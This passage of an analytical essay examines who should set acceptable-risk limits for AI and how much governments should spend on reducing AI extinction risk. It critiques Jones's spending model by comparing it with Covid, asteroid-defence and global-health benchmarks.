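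*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, saying that it warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". The charge compares the company's beliefs with its own conduct, so it does not depend on all hazards deserving the same limit. Anthropic's best answer is that taking part makes disaster less likely than leaving the work to others would. The charge stands if taking part speeds up the race, or if the company passes up a realistic chance of an agreement.

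### Who may set the limit?

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk to the public is acceptable after weighing it against the benefits, and inspectors check that companies comply. AI companies, by contrast, largely govern themselves.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to this on democratic grounds. They draw on the later writings of the engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others, and that a society where experts decide is on the way to autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over the decision. They say these groups use the fear of losing an arms race with China to justify looser standards for military AI than the United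 States kept during its nuclear race with the Soviet Union.

They also regard talk of extinction as speculative, and think it has helped the companies set the terms of the debate. But their case for democratic control does not depend on that view. If Hubinger is right, a few companies are imposing an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it. Even if he is wrong, those companies have had far too much influence over what the public fears and will tolerate.

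Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. A public decision would also help with the calculations in Jones's model, which depend on how much people value wealth, longer lives and future generations. AI developers have no special knowledge of these values.

Democratic choice would not make the limits for AI and reactors equal, and might not make them consistent. A majority can prefer one safety programme to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Voters may also know as little about AI as they do about how many people die on trains, and voters in one country cannot consent for people in another who would face the same risk of extinction. But legislators can set a limit, stated as a probability and a severity of harm, before a particular system is ready, and say which benefits would justify an exception. Critics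 could then compare that limit with the one for reactors and ask legislators to explain the difference.

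## Does spending on other dangers show what to spend on AI risk?

Critics also compare what governments spend on different dangers. DT Next's *Future-proofing* gives an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States alone gave up about 4 per cent of its annual GDP. A government that thinks AI is at least as deadly as Covid seems to treat the two inconsistently.

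### Covid and the price of a life

Jones (2025) makes this charge most fully in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Covid posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans cut back economic activity sharply in response. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Jones infers that spending a comparable amount to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile.

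His second benchmark is the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk is spread over 20 years, the amount comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year.

The two benchmarks give different amounts. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, but 4 per cent of GDP is only $3,400 per person. Jones concedes that there is little sense that the Covid response was optimal. According to Gilson (2026), Jones thinks the pandemic shows how easily people can justify large spending to prevent deaths, whether or not they spent the right amount. But if the amount was wrong, what people spent on Covid doesn't show what they should spend on AI risk.

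The 0.3 per cent is also the wrong number for calculating the price per life saved. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans despite the precautions, so the figure roughly describes the risk that remained. The price per life saved is the lost output divided by the number of deaths the precautions prevented, which Jones does not estimate. That price is about $1.1 million if the precautions prevented as many deaths as occurred, and about $3.4 million if they prevented a third as many.

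### What the money would buy

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1 per cent risk, and spending might remove only a little of it. Jones's model allows for this. People spend a fixed share of GDP on safety for ten years, after which AI kills everyone with probability

δ = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·(1 − ξ)ᶻ.

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and z is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable part. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

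In Jones's model, people choose the level of spending that best balances consumption now against the chance of a long life afterwards. In the baseline case, they spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. The table gives Jones's results under several assumptions. The last column divides the spending by the reduction in risk, assuming GDP of $85,000 per person.

| Assumption | Best spending (share of GDP a year) | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Cost per American life saved |
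|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.33 | $40 million |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 | $25 million |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 | $64 million |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.07 | $75 million |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.07 | $83 million |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. All these figures exclude future generations. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5 per cent.

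These answers are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million, since the spending in every row of the table costs more than twice that per life saved. This seems to be because the model weighs the safety bought by ten years of spending against the consumption people lose in only one of those years. If we count the lost consumption in all ten years, even the first dollar spent in the baseline saves American lives at a cost of about $24.5 million each, so the best amount to spend is zero. The same error would inflate the simulation results.

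The general argument still holds if the risk is larger. With an initial risk of 5 per cent, the lower of the two survey medians, the first dollar saves lives at a cost of about $4.9 million each, and large spending is worthwhile again. But Jones's claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify large spending needs more optimistic assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk, as does the statement in Jones's conference slides that spending $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify.

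Other models show that the answer depends on how much the spending reduces the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it is estimated at only 1 per cent. They compare a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe, so they assume that giving up this consumption removes the danger completely.

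Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a scenario in which an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. The chance of losing control of AI falls from 25 to 14 per cent, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. That 11-point cut is 33 times as large as the cut in Jones's baseline, which costs more than a year and a half of GDP. Gan acknowledges that the scenario's numbers come from judgments built into it, but Jones's assumption that a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk is also a judgment.

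It is also unclear what the money would pay for. Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the danger is to slow AI down dramatically. In his *Discussion* of Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari doubts that anyone can separate investment in safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI. If they are right, what people would mainly give up for safety is getting AI's benefits sooner, and a comparison with research budgets leaves out most of that loss.

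### What asteroid spending implies

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more in reducing the danger from AI, but doubts that Covid shows how much people are willing to pay. She thinks asteroids are a closer match, because a large one could kill everyone and any country that deflects it protects all the others.

She works out the American price of a life from the planetary defence programme at NASA, the US space agency. The programme's best-known mission, DART, deliberately changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Her sum goes as follows:

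1. An asteroid that could bring down civilisation arrives with a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year.
2. One that could destroy a city arrives with a probability of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the United States.
3. Together these give a risk of about 2.4 in 1,000,000 a year, or 2.4 in 100,000 over ten years.
4. If the programme halved that risk, it saved each American a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of death.
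5. Across 340 million people, that comes to about 4,080 expected lives.
6. The programme cost at most $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life.

Jones's benchmark for the same purpose is $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives.

Chevalier calls the halving a guess. Her calculation also treats an asteroid that destroys one city as killing all 340 million Americans. Counting only the larger asteroids reduces the lives saved to about 2,430 and raises the price per life saved to $1.2 million. But she thinks the programme, with some spending on upkeep, may have halved the risk permanently, and counting later decades would lower the price. After these corrections, the price is probably still well below $7.5 million.

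But a low cost per life does not by itself show that a government puts a low price on life. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for 10 dollars may have been willing to pay 500. To show that the United States would not pay more than $0.75 million per life, Chevalier has to assume that further spending would have saved lives at the same rate and that the government chose not to spend more. She states the first assumption explicitly and notes that the implied price would be higher if it were false. There is some evidence for the second assumption. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the larger nearby asteroids by 2020, then left the search largely unfunded for years.

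Wolff's *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* describes a similar calculation that Richard Posner made in 2004. A British task force had put the chance of an asteroid collision that would kill 1.5 billion people at 1 in 250,000 a year, which is 6,000 expected deaths a year. Posner valued each at $2 million and concluded that spending up to $12 billion a year was justified. The United States was spending $3.9 million a year on tracking large objects in space. Dividing that by 6,000 gives $650 per life, although Wolff's paper gives $800.

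Even the $650 figure assumes that tracking would prevent all of those deaths, but finding an asteroid does not move it. The figure also counts deaths worldwide. If about one in 20 victims were American, the cost per American life saved would be $13,000. Chevalier's figure is far higher mainly because she counts only Americans and because spending has grown greatly, to about $300 million in 2025.

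### Why spending on asteroids is low

Chevalier offers several explanations. One is that the public may think losing everyone is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, while Jones has to assume the two are equally bad. That view would justify spending less, but most people who reject Jones's assumption do so because extinction would also destroy the future, which would justify spending more.

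Another explanation is that countries share the benefits of asteroid defense. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic mainly protects herself, and a government can give its vaccines to its own citizens first, but it cannot deflect an asteroid only for them. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and that most countries spend almost nothing.

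This explains why the world as a whole spends too little, but not why the American price is so low. Her sum already includes only Americans. A government that valued its own citizens at $7.5 million each would gain by spending more even if it cared nothing for foreigners and no other country contributed, so it would hold back only if it expected someone else to act.

Sharing is a bigger obstacle with AI than with asteroids. Other countries could respond to American restrictions on AI by developing it faster, whereas they cannot make asteroids more dangerous in response to an American deflection. A measure that would reduce AI risk if every country adopted it might achieve much less if only one did, so the cost per life saved could be much higher.

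Chevalier's remaining explanation is that the public finds very small probabilities hard to understand. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it at all. People may want protection without being able to judge whether $300 million a year is enough. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, where even the probability is a matter of opinion. If she is right, the low spending on asteroid defence is a mistake, and using it to set spending on AI risk would repeat that mistake.

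### Cheaper lives elsewhere

Critics also bring the opposite charge against Jones. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), discusses his paper; its title means that spending should be over a thousand times higher. The commenter Midtermist12 replied that consistent reasoning about cost-effectiveness leads to a different conclusion, because the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or one two-thousandth of $10 million. The same money would save far more lives there, with much less doubt about whether it worked.

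The $5,000 figure is a fair summary of the evidence. GiveWell (2021), an organisation that evaluates charities, now estimates that saving a life costs between $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $5,500 with malaria nets. But the comparison is between the cost of saving a life in one place and the most that a government would pay to save one in another. The relevant figure for AI is the cost of safety spending per life saved, and on that measure the charge is still strong if Jones's baseline is right. Even if we count all 8 billion people, the first dollar spent on AI safety saves lives at a cost of about $1 million each, some 200 times the cost with malaria nets.

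Other assumptions reverse the result. To match a cost of $5,000 per life, $100 million of safety spending must save 20,000 lives in expectation, which means cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 400,000. Jones's baseline implies a cut of only about 1 in 83 million. Someone who thinks a few good research teams could do much better than that will prefer AI safety, even if they attach no value to future generations.

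The answer also depends on the amount spent. A comment under the forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* suggests that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and the next more than $100 billion. Health charities face rising costs too. GiveWell reports that similar malaria programmes cost $3,500 per life saved in one part of Nigeria and $6,500 in Togo. It has directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities since 2009. At $5,000 per life, spending 1 per cent of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year, would save about 62 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who die worldwide each year from all causes, so nobody could spend all of a budget that large at the present price.

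Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones values only American lives, as government analyses usually do. A government that does the same in all its decisions can coherently pay millions to save an American and refuse $5,000 to save a child in Nigeria, however objectionable that is. It cannot coherently count foreign lives to justify spending on AI and ignore them when it decides on malaria. A donor who counts everyone equally cannot defend the difference this way and has to compare the two causes directly.

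### Which price should change?

Spending on other dangers varies so widely that anyone who wants a particular answer about AI can find a benchmark to support it. Americans gave up 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid, and Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent on climate change. Asteroid defence gets about a thousandth of 1 per cent. According to the argument for a uniform price, the cost of saving one more life should be the same in each case, but that does not establish which of these amounts is right.

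The commuter faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since she prices a reactor micromort at 50 dollars and a road micromort at 5 dollars. She could use 5 dollars for both, 50 for both or any price in between, and the conflict between her prices doesn't show which to choose.

With a fixed budget, the difference in the cost of saving a life shows which way to move money, as it did for rail and buses. But the comparison has to use the cost of saving one more life rather than the average cost of saving past ones, and it doesn't show whether the whole budget should be larger.

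To argue from Covid spending for higher spending on AI safety, Jones must assume that the Covid spending was worth its cost and have evidence that safety spending would prevent deaths about as cheaply. Someone who thinks the shutdowns went too far can accept every number in his comparison and still conclude that governments should spend less on the next pandemic.

Citing asteroid spending to defend low spending on AI assumes that the $0.75 million figure reflects a considered judgment. Neglect explains the figure at least as well, given what Congress did after 2005. The asteroid budget's growth from $3.9 million to $300 million also suggests that the earlier amount did not reflect a settled view of what a life is worth. Chevalier uses the figure to make a different argument. She allows that Jones's calculations may show what the country ought to spend, and argues that actual spending on extinction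 risks falls far short of that.

The third possibility is that the cases differ. Wolff imagines a new form of nuclear power with the same chance of killing 1.5 billion people as Posner's asteroid, and thinks that people would be much less calm about it. Unlike asteroids, the plants would be optional and would earn profits that could pay for safety. AI resembles the plants in both respects. A person who relies on this difference can support spending more per life on AI risk than on asteroids, provided she would say the same about engineered viruses and other dangers that people create for gain.

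None of these premises establishes how much a given amount of spending would reduce AI risk. If the United States valued its citizens at $7.5 million each, removing the rest of the asteroid risk for the next decade would be worth about $31 billion, or ten times the total budget for that decade at the present $300 million a year. Engineers can estimate roughly what a better telescope or another deflection mission would achieve for that money, but nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence how much the next $31 billion of AI safety research would reduce the chance of extinction.
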